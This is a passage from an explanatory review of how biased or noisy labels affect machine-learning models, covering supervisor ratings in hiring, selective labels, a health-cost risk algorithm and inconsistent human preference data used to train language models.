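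Where the AUC for telling the two groups apart was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabeled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Jones and colleagues explain that a network that can't separate the groups applies what it learned from the correctly labeled group to both. The yes/no labels also limited the loss, because a diluted bias often leaves the predicted probability on the correct side of the cutoff. A firm that ranks applicants by predicted rating doesn't have this second protection.

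### One supervisor for a whole department

Leniency can have the same effect as bias against a group, even if no supervisor favors any kind of worker. Suppose one lenient supervisor rates all the warehouse staff 0.4 points too high, and all of them, but no other employees, have a forklift license. A model trained on these ratings will associate the license with higher ratings and favor applicants who have one, even for office jobs.

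With only one supervisor per department, the ratings would look the same if the warehouse staff really did better work. Hiring more warehouse staff doesn't help, because the same supervisor rates them all. Jackson and colleagues found that leniency accounted for 21.9 percent of the variance in single scores at the British manufacturer. If the same share applies here and ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, leniency has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. That is the typical error in a department's average with one supervisor, whether there are 20 workers or 200. If ten supervisors shared the workers equally, the typical error would be about 0.10 points.

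Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They used 2,394 images of skin lesions that several annotators had outlined, some tightly and some loosely. In one condition, they used outlines from loose annotators for all the images of darker skin and left the outlines for the other images unchanged. Real annotators had drawn all the outlines, but assigning them this way turned a difference in style into a systematic difference between groups.

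The size of the department also matters. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognize dense breast tissue in X-rays from three makers of scanner. The networks could identify the maker perfectly, as a model might identify a department. For one maker at a time, the researchers took 30 percent of the patients in the second-densest category and changed their labels from dense to not dense. They then chose a cutoff that gave 10 percent false alarms on a separate validation set, using either the correct labels or labels with the same bias. These are the shares of truly dense images from the affected maker that the network detected:

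| Maker with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

Detection for the other two makers stayed close to normal when the wrong labels affected one of the smaller makers, but when they affected Hologic, the network's internal representation of dense tissue shifted for all three. The network could still detect dense tissue well at a cutoff based on correct labels. With biased validation labels, however, many correct detections counted as false alarms, so the researchers' procedure set a much stricter cutoff, and detection for the other two makers fell to about 83 or 84 percent. By analogy, a supervisor who gives unusual ratings in a small department mostly distorts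 predictions for people who resemble that department's staff, while one who rates most of the firm can shift the standard for everyone.

Stanley and colleagues also put the wrong labels in a random third of the images, which the network could not tell apart from the rest. Detection hardly changed when the cutoff was based on correct labels, but it fell from about 91 to 83 percent when the cutoff was based on biased validation labels. The fall occurred in all three thirds, including the two with correct training labels.

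### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting training to ignore the useless ones. This generally works if label errors are unrelated to the features and there is enough data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when the errors are systematic, adding a feature can make predictions of the target outcome worse. This happens if the model's prediction is linear in the new feature and, among people who are alike on the features already in the model, the new feature correlates positively with the label and negatively with the target outcome, or the other way round.

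One example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose people's neighborhoods have no effect on how many offenses they commit, but police make more arrests per offense in some neighborhoods than in others. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If past behavior predicts future behavior, that person will probably also commit fewer offenses in the future, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that learns from arrests and knows the neighborhood will rate that person as the higher risk.

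Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write this example as a set of linear equations. Their simulation gives a strength of 0.4 to the effects of neighborhood and behavior on arrests, and to the link between past and future behavior. With no effect of neighborhood on behavior, the equations imply the following mean squared errors, on a scale where giving everyone the same score has an error of 1:

| Features in the model | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offenses |
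|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

A developer who has only arrest records can calculate the first column but not the second. To that developer, including neighborhood seems to improve the model, but the model then predicts offenses worse than if it gave everyone the same score.

The hiring firm could have this problem if it used the model to choose whom to promote. If two workers both have a past rating of 4, the one with the more lenient supervisor has probably done weaker work. That worker will also probably get the higher rating next year if both keep their supervisors.

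Opposite signs guarantee harm in a linear model, but a feature can also do harm without them. Let *c* be the new feature's slope in predicting the label and *t* its slope in predicting the target, in both cases holding the other features fixed. Let *v* be the variance in the new feature that the others don't explain. Adding the feature changes the mean squared error on the target by

*c*(*c* − 2*t*)*v*

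If the labels are unbiased, *c* equals *t* and the change is −*t*²*v*, an improvement. If *c* is positive, the feature makes predictions worse whenever *t* is less than half of *c*. Suppose having a forklift license goes with work that is 0.1 points better, but the supervisor's leniency raises the difference in ratings to 0.5. The model then predicts performance better without the license. If the real difference were 0.5, the same leniency would raise the difference in ratings to 0.9, and the model would predict better with the license despite the bias.

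The firm can calculate *c* from its records, but it has to make assumptions about *t*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues checked their argument on health data that included a more direct measure of the target. They trained two models to predict patients' medical costs, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer features was better at finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

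### Adding data on the disadvantaged group

People often collect more data on a group when a model does badly for it, but in the two-group example this could make the model less accurate. If an applicant's features are related to performance in the same way in both groups, a model trained only on the first group's ratings will be accurate for everyone. Adding the second group's ratings would only introduce the 0.3-point penalty.

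In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of missing data and biased labels in eight cases from seven datasets. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of its favorable labels to unfavorable ones. They tested the models on the original labels, which they treated as unbiased. Their main measure was the gap between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups in the share of truly favorable cases that the model recognized.

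Removing the disadvantaged group entirely produced a statistically significant increase in the gap in only two of the eight cases. Changing labels usually did more damage, especially where the other features could identify the group. Four of the cases show the pattern:

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | AUC for identifying the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
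|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Disease in chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The gap between the groups barely changed in the last row, but this is misleading because the model became nearly useless for both. When all the favorable labels for Black defendants were wrong, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model recognized fell from 68 to 7 percent among Black defendants and from 85 to 22 percent among white defendants. Race was hard to predict from the features, so the model applied much of the bias to both groups.

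Ceccon and colleagues then tested whether it was better to include the disadvantaged group in the training data with 20 percent of its favorable labels changed or to leave it out. Including the group widened the gap in six of the eight cases, and they conclude that leaving it out may be preferable when its labels are biased. The evidence is thin, because in five of those six cases the difference was smaller than its standard deviation over repeated runs. In the sixth case, predicting high incomes for unmarried people, including them widened the gap by 0.13. Including them with their original labels also widened it by 0.07, so the changed labels account for only about half of the increase.

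Leaving a group out can also widen the gap. When the researchers removed women from the income data, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, the same as when they kept women in and changed 20 percent of the women's favorable labels. The model trained only on men applied the patterns it learned from them to women, but the same features apparently did not predict income in quite the same way for women.

### Passing a fairness test with biased labels

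The firm could check whether its model treats groups equally, but most of the usual tests compare predictions with the labels. Suppose there are 100 workers in each of two groups, and 50 in each group are good. Supervisors label the first group correctly but mark 20 of the second group's good workers as poor. One model reproduces the labels exactly, and another accepts exactly the good workers. In the table, each cell gives the figure for the first group and then for the second:

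| | Model that copies the labels | Model that finds the good workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers accepted | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
| Accepted among those labeled good | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Accepted among those labeled poor | 0%, 0% | 0%, 29% |
| Labeled good among those accepted | 100%, 100% | 100%, 60% |
| Accepted among those who really are good | 100%, 60% | 100%, 100% |

The model that copies the labels passes every test that uses them, although it rejects 40 percent of the second group's good workers. The correct model fails two of these tests because it seems to accept too many poor workers from the second group. If the firm adjusted the correct model until it passed, the second group's good workers would be worse off. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) note in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* that most fairness constraints in training also assume accurate labels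 and are ineffective when the labeling is biased.

Checking whether predicted probabilities match recorded frequencies can also miss label bias. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), predicted probabilities for the affected group always matched the frequencies of the biased label, but matched those of the true label less closely as the bias grew.

The first model in the table does fail demographic parity, which compares the groups' acceptance rates without using the labels. But unequal acceptance rates can also reflect a real difference in performance, and a firm that trusts its ratings will probably interpret the gap that way.

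Fawkes and colleagues studied how much wrong labels could distort the result of a fairness test. They set a limit on the share of wrong labels, then calculated the greatest unfairness possible under any pattern of errors that fitted the data and their causal assumptions. They did this for 14 standard datasets, using several kinds of model trained to pass different fairness tests. They did the same for two other problems, people missing from the data and decisions that affect the outcome.

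Demographic parity was the most robust fairness test. Tests that compare error rates were less robust, and the least robust were those that compare how often the model's predictions are right, such as the share of accepted workers who are good. In one income dataset, if up to 5 percent of the labels were wrong and up to 5 percent of the population was missing, a model trained to have equal error rates could have had the largest difference in error rates mathematically possible.

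These are worst cases, and extra assumptions can narrow them considerably. Suppose supervisors never mark a poor worker as good, and the good workers they miss are a random selection within each group. The workers labeled good are then a fair sample of the group's good workers, so the model's acceptance rate among them is a fair estimate of its acceptance rate among all the group's good workers. Fawkes and colleagues prove a version of this result that holds however many good workers the supervisors miss, provided the label errors are unrelated to the model's predictions among good workers in the same group. The model that copies the labels violates this condition as badly as possible, because it rejects every good worker the supervisors missed.

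## Hiring and health models trained on flawed outcomes

There is very little field evidence on how bias in supervisors' ratings carries through to hiring. To trace it, researchers would need ratings with a known bias, a model that a firm trained on them and used, and a measure of the new hires' work that did not come from supervisors. The closest hiring studies use practice data, simulated performance, or a firm's own decisions about whom to interview and hire.

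### Models that predict performance

*Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression in Personnel Selection* (Epistola, 2022) compared how well ordinary regression and six machine-learning methods predicted job performance ratings. The 311 employee records came from a dataset that simulates personnel data for teaching, so the ratings are not evidence about real supervisors. On 75 records held back from training, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.71 for a decision tree and between 0.60 and 0.70 for the other methods, including regression. None of the machine-learning methods differed significantly from regression, though 75 records are too few to detect a modest difference.

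The results have little bearing on hiring because the strongest predictor was how often an employee had been late in the past month. A firm can't know this about an applicant, and a supervisor may well have it in mind when choosing a rating.

Epistola also tested whether the same predicted score corresponded to the same average rating for men and women, and for white and non-white employees. Only ridge regression, which shrinks the weights that ordinary regression would use, passed for both sex and race. Its weights were very close to those of ordinary regression, which failed for sex, so the difference in results may be due to chance. The test also treats the ratings as correct.

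Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, examined what happens when developers force a model to select groups at more equal rates. They proved that the best such model ranks candidates by

*E*[*L* | *x*] + *λ* × *P*(minority | *x*)

The first term is the label that an ordinary model would predict. The second is a bonus for candidates who probably belong to the minority group, and *λ* grows as the required selection rates become more equal. US law generally prevents the model from using a candidate's race directly, so race has to be estimated from the other features. Minority candidates whose features resemble the majority's get a smaller bonus and can lose their places.

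Zhang and colleagues simulated job performance and five common selection measures, such as ability tests and structured interviews. In 90 percent of 4,320 runs, minority and majority candidates with the same score performed significantly differently. In one set of simulations, they adjusted the model so that the minority's selection rate was at least 70 percent of the majority's. The adjusted model rejected more than 20 percent of the minority candidates whom an ordinary model would have selected.

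Zhang and colleagues call the difference between groups predictive bias, which is correct if the labels are accurate. But in the earlier example, supervisors rate one group 0.3 points too low, so a bonus with *λ* = 0.3 would exactly cancel the penalty that an ordinary model learns. In practice, developers choose *λ* to reach a required ratio of selection rates, so *λ* would match the supervisors' bias only by chance.

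The same article includes a study of 2,501 real applicants for US service jobs. Its label was the company's decision whether to let each applicant through to the next stage, which 60 percent of White applicants, 46 percent of Black applicants and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants passed. The most accurate model used interview transcripts and questionnaires, and agreed with the company about 70.6 percent of applicants outside its training data. When it selected half of the applicants, it largely reproduced the company's disparities:

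| Selection rate compared with White applicants | Company | Model | Model after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Hispanic applicants | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

For the last column, the researchers added copies or synthetic versions of successful Black and Hispanic applicants to the training data until every group had the same success rate. This changed the model's choices only slightly, and its agreement with the company fell to 69.3 percent. The study had no data on anyone's later job performance, so it can't show whether the rebalanced model was worse. If the company had been wrongly rejecting minority applicants, a better model would also have agreed with it less.

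### Ratings exist only for people the firm hired

That company had made a decision about every applicant, so no labels were missing. Performance ratings, by contrast, are selective labels, because a firm can rate only the people it hires. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a Fortune 500 firm that received 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The firm interviewed 5.4 percent of applicants and hired 0.6 percent. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings.

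Missing labels can make a model's estimates imprecise or biased. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model would select 50 theater majors for interviews, but recruiters have interviewed only five of them. If recruiters chose those five for reasons unrelated to quality, the model's estimate for theater majors is imprecise but right on average. If the five impressed the recruiters with something the data don't record, the model will overestimate the quality of the other 45.

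Some developers fill the gap by predicting the recruiter's decision, or by recording everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues avoided both methods because either would confuse the recruiter's decision with its quality. They trained only on the 2,617 applicants the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and their main label was whether the firm then hired the applicant.

### Choosing people in order to learn about them

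Li and colleagues compared two models on the 39,947 applicants who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. A conventional supervised model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other model explored, which means that it gave extra credit to applicants it was uncertain about. Its score was

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*(*x*)

*B*(*x*) is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data, and it shrinks as the data grows to include more people like them. If the only feature were a yes/no trait, and a share *p* of *n* past interviewees had it, *B* for an applicant with the trait would be √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). With 2,617 interviewees, the bonus (1.96 × *B*) would be about 0.17 for a trait that 5 percent had and about 0.04 for one that half had.

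Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had actually interviewed:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

About 13 percent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The supervised model would have selected less than half as many of them for interviews as the recruiters did, while the exploring model would have selected more than twice as many. Both models also selected better candidates by the firm's own standard. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share.

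Selective labels also make these results harder to check. The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred the missing outcomes from interviewees with similar features, which works only if recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data. This assumption has some support, because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient recruiters.

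Such estimates aren't needed when the comparison is limited to people who were actually interviewed. Li and colleagues built a third model, the recruiter model, to imitate the recruiters' preferences. The firm hired about 17 percent of the interviewees ranked in the top half by the supervised model alone, compared with 7 percent of those ranked there by the recruiter model alone. The result for the exploring model was similar.

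The gain looks smaller among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 percent. Both differences could be due to chance.

The study also used old records rather than a live trial, so each model could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also chosen. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. The greater diversity of the exploring model's selections therefore came from giving unusual applicants a chance, and the study can't show what a firm would eventually learn by interviewing them.

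The hiring decision is also a human judgment. After the interviews, the firm's staff graded candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit, then voted on whether to make an offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions may be biased, and describe their study as a test of whether models can improve the firm's choices by its own standards. Exploration adds missing labels without correcting any bias in how the staff judge candidates.

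The available ratings are too few to show whether the models found better workers, and they cover only people who passed the firm's interviews. Among the 180 rated employees, those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get the top rating. Scores from the two models trained on hiring were weakly and positively correlated with top ratings, but this could easily be chance.

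### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model

A recruiter who never interviews graduates of little-known colleges produces no evidence about them, but one who occasionally interviews them on a whim creates a small, accidental experiment. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model can learn from enough of these experiments to undo part of the recruiters' bias.

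In Cowgill's theory, a recruiter must choose which of two types of candidate to interview. The stronger type passes the interview with probability *p*₁ and the weaker type with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiter is biased toward the weaker type, but random influences such as the weather sometimes outweigh the bias. The recruiter therefore picks the stronger type with probability *q*, which is at most one half.

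The training data record only who received an offer, so anyone who did not get an interview counts as a failure. With enough data, a model learns a success rate of *q p*₁ for the stronger type and (1 − *q*)*p*₀ for the weaker one. It then always picks the type with the higher rate, which is the stronger type if

*q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

Suppose the stronger type passes 40 percent of interviews and the weaker type 20 percent, so *q* has to exceed one third:

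| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Recorded success rate, stronger type | Recorded success rate, weaker type | Recruiter's picks who pass | Model's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% of the time | 10% | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% of the time | 16% | 12% | 28% | 40% |

A perfectly consistent recruiter gives the model nothing to learn from, so it copies the recruiter's bias. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the model adds to the bias by removing the accidents that occasionally helped stronger candidates. With more inconsistency, the model reverses the recruiter's preference but still underestimates the stronger type, whose recorded success rate is only a third higher than the other type's when the true rate is twice as high.

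The larger the difference that the recruiter's bias hides, the less inconsistency is needed. If the two types passed 60 and 10 percent of interviews, *q* would only need to exceed one seventh.

This randomness affects who gets an interview, whereas random label error affects how someone records the result. It also has to be unrelated to the candidates' quality. If recruiters interviewed graduates of little-known colleges only when those graduates had an exceptional recommendation, the model would learn about exceptional graduates rather than typical ones.

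The model will choose the stronger type only if interviewers also score that type fairly enough. If they wrongly fail a share *d* of the stronger candidates who deserve to pass, that type's recorded success rate falls to *q*(1 − *d*)*p*₁. In the last row of the table, the model goes back to choosing the weaker type once *d* exceeds 25 percent. Above 50 percent, no amount of inconsistency in choosing interviewees can help, even if the recruiter picks at random. Cowgill proves that such a limit exists in general. The theory does not yet allow for random errors in scoring.

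### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested a model at a large company that was hiring software engineers. Its developers had trained it on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer, and as in the theory, they counted everyone without an interview as a failure. Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. A random half of these applicants automatically got an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening. Interviewers did not know about the experiment.

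Human screeners would have rejected about 30 percent of the applicants whom the model approved. These applicants passed their interviews 37 percent of the time. They were 14 percent more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by lines of code added or deleted. Lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work, but they come from the company's software records rather than a supervisor's opinion.

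The gains came from less traditional candidates, such as people without a referral, work experience or a degree from an elite college. Cowgill notes that a model can give a trait a negative weight and still help people who have it. If the model penalizes inexperience less than recruiters did, inexperienced applicants are better off with the model.

The experiment is strong evidence that this model found good candidates whom people had missed, but weaker evidence for Cowgill's explanation. In the March 2020 draft, Cowgill states that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently, but does not include the supporting analysis. The experiment also covered only one occupation at one location.

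Li and colleagues' supervised model, by contrast, selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters did, although these recruiters were also inconsistent. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency approved 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th. But strict and lenient recruiters appeared to rank applicants in much the same order, so a lenient recruiter mostly approved more of the same kinds of people. Cowgill's theory, however, requires recruiters to sometimes prefer a different kind of person. Cowgill also suggests that recruiters may be inconsistent enough about college majors or grades for a model to correct their biases about these traits, but too consistent about race or gender.

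### Health costs as a label for medical need

A label can be badly biased even if it doesn't record anyone's opinion. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped a large US hospital choose patients for a program of extra care. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Costs come from billing records, and the algorithm did not use race as an input.

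At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking it against its own label would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. In the notation for labels, *S* was negative for Black patients.

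The researchers calculated that the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff.

They also trained new models on the same patients' data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer then worked with them on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent.

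The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the count would understate their needs. But the researchers could compare it with laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

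## Inconsistent preferences in alignment data

Developers who train language models on human preferences rarely have an independent measurement to check the labels against. As Huang, Zong and colleagues note in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), most of the tasks being labeled are open-ended and seldom have a single correct answer. An annotator's choice may be careless, biased, or just different from what someone else would want, and the recorded label looks the same in each case.

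### From choices to reward scores

Annotators choosing between two answers may also record how strongly they prefer one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, participants used a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behavior, leaving 821 from 87 people.

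Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If a reward model gives two answers the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

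Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many people compare the same two answers and a share *p* of them pick A, the best-fitting gap is

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model without a reward model, but they use the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

### How wrong labels shrink the gaps

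Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores should then be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 20 percent of labels flip at random, the share of labels favoring A is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74, and the learned gap is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Answer A still scores higher, but by less than half as much as it should.

The loss is larger for stronger preferences:

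| True share preferring A | True gap | Share favoring A after 20% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

With 20 percent of labels flipped, the reward gap between two answers cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An answer that almost everybody rejects then looks only slightly worse than one that most people reject.

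Flips are also likely to be more common on some requests than on others. Suppose that on each of two requests, careful judges would prefer the better answer 90 percent of the time. If 5 percent of labels flip on the easy request and 40 percent flip on the hard one, the learned gaps are 1.82 and 0.32. The better answer still scores higher on both requests, but by much less on the hard one. When developers then train a language model to raise its scores, producing the better answer to the hard request raises them only slightly.

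Taking a majority vote widens the learned gap between two answers. Huang and colleagues object that common training methods treat a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the majority of five randomly chosen people will favor A about 68 percent of the time, so the learned gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. The wider gap is useful if A is the better answer and the minority made mistakes, but it overstates the preference if the minority wanted something different.

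### Judging the same pair twice

The hypothetical flip rate of 20 percent is close to what one small test implies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some of their pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons.

Suppose everyone has a fixed preference about each pair and picks the wrong answer with probability *f*, independently each time. Their two choices then match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

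(1 − *f*)² + *f*²

With *f* = 0.2, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Among the 29 pairs where people had first called one answer only slightly better, they chose the same answer again 17 times, or 58.6 percent, which implies a flip rate of about 29 percent. Among the other 46, they chose the same answer again 34 times, which implies a flip rate of about 15 percent. With so few people and pairs, these rates are rough, and the result for the 29 pairs is hard to distinguish from guessing.

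Supervisors appear to be more consistent than the people who compared chatbot answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.81 between one supervisor's repeated ratings means that the supervisor will put two random workers in the same order in both ratings about 80 percent of the time. The people comparing chatbot answers agreed with their own earlier choices only about as often as two different supervisors agree with each other. The comparison is loose because two answers to one request may be closer in quality than two random workers.

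The researchers responded by testing reward models only on pairs where people had judged one answer much better than the other. This makes the test more dependable, but it covers only easier cases.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Calculating flip rates assumes that people have a preference and sometimes report it wrongly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

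Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, and looked for them in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. The researchers searched it for cases where someone had scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average difference of 35 points:

| Kind of response | Meaning | Cases | Example |
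|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference but answers anyway | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The score reflects a problem with the task or how the person did it | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
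| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The search left out everyone who gave similar scores both times, so the 57 percent figure is not the share of all preference labels that come from people with no opinion. The researchers also used their own judgment to sort the cases. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. But someone with a stable opinion of a greeting might interpret the scale differently from one day to the next, scoring the greeting 50 because there is nothing special about it and later 100 because there is nothing wrong with it.

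The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. For three pairs that they judged equivalent apart from wording, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons. In four other pairs, one request was supposed to be more harmful, but people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9 percent of 392 comparisons.

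Two of the equivalent pairs show how wording can produce either random or systematic error. One pair was about finding weaknesses in an app, with one version written from a security researcher's viewpoint and the other from a student's. About 22 percent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes nearly canceled out. The other pair was about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. About 24 percent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding raters would not remove that 15-point difference, but it may not be an error. One version was about rapidly increasing reactivity and the other about maximizing power output, and a reasonable person could find the first more alarming. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

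### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent people affect the overall verdict on a request. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the person's ratings

The researchers treated a low average ratio as a sign of stable preferences. The more consistent half of people rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. To simulate a small labeling project, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per request and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50.

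The article reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of requests, but its appendix gives a smaller figure. The researchers compared verdicts drawn from all annotators with verdicts drawn from only half of them. The verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 percent) when they used the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3 percent) when they used the less consistent half. Only the sum of these percentages comes close to 18.6, so removing the inconsistent half seems to have changed about one verdict in nine rather than nearly one in five.

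Even that figure does not show that the removed ratings were bad, because the ratio compares ratings of different requests. Suppose one request asks how to recognize a fraudulent email and another asks for help writing one. Someone who rates them 20 and 90 will have a higher variance within the fraud theme than someone who rates both 90, and may count as less consistent despite judging more carefully. This could happen often, because PluriHarms includes mild and severe versions of many harms by design. It could also help explain why the supposedly inconsistent people were more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting such people's ratings would produce a better reward model.

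Li, Mire and colleagues treat disagreement in the same ratings as information about people's values. They asked participants to rate harm according to their own values, so two people could give different ratings without either making a mistake. Participants disagreed most about requests of intermediate to fairly high harm. Personal traits such as education and experience of online abuse explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model allowed for combinations of traits. Safety models also predicted a person's ratings better once adapted to that person.

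If everyone's ratings were random, adapting to individuals would not help, so some of the disagreement must be stable. But part of the improvement could come from learning that certain people rate everything higher, which is weak evidence about their values. Neither study can cleanly separate these sources without asking the same people about the same requests again.

### Labels that software flags as suspect

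Repeat judgments are scarce, so researchers sometimes use software to estimate how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues applied a program called Cleanlab to five common datasets. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples and flags labels that conflict with a high-confidence prediction.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
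| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
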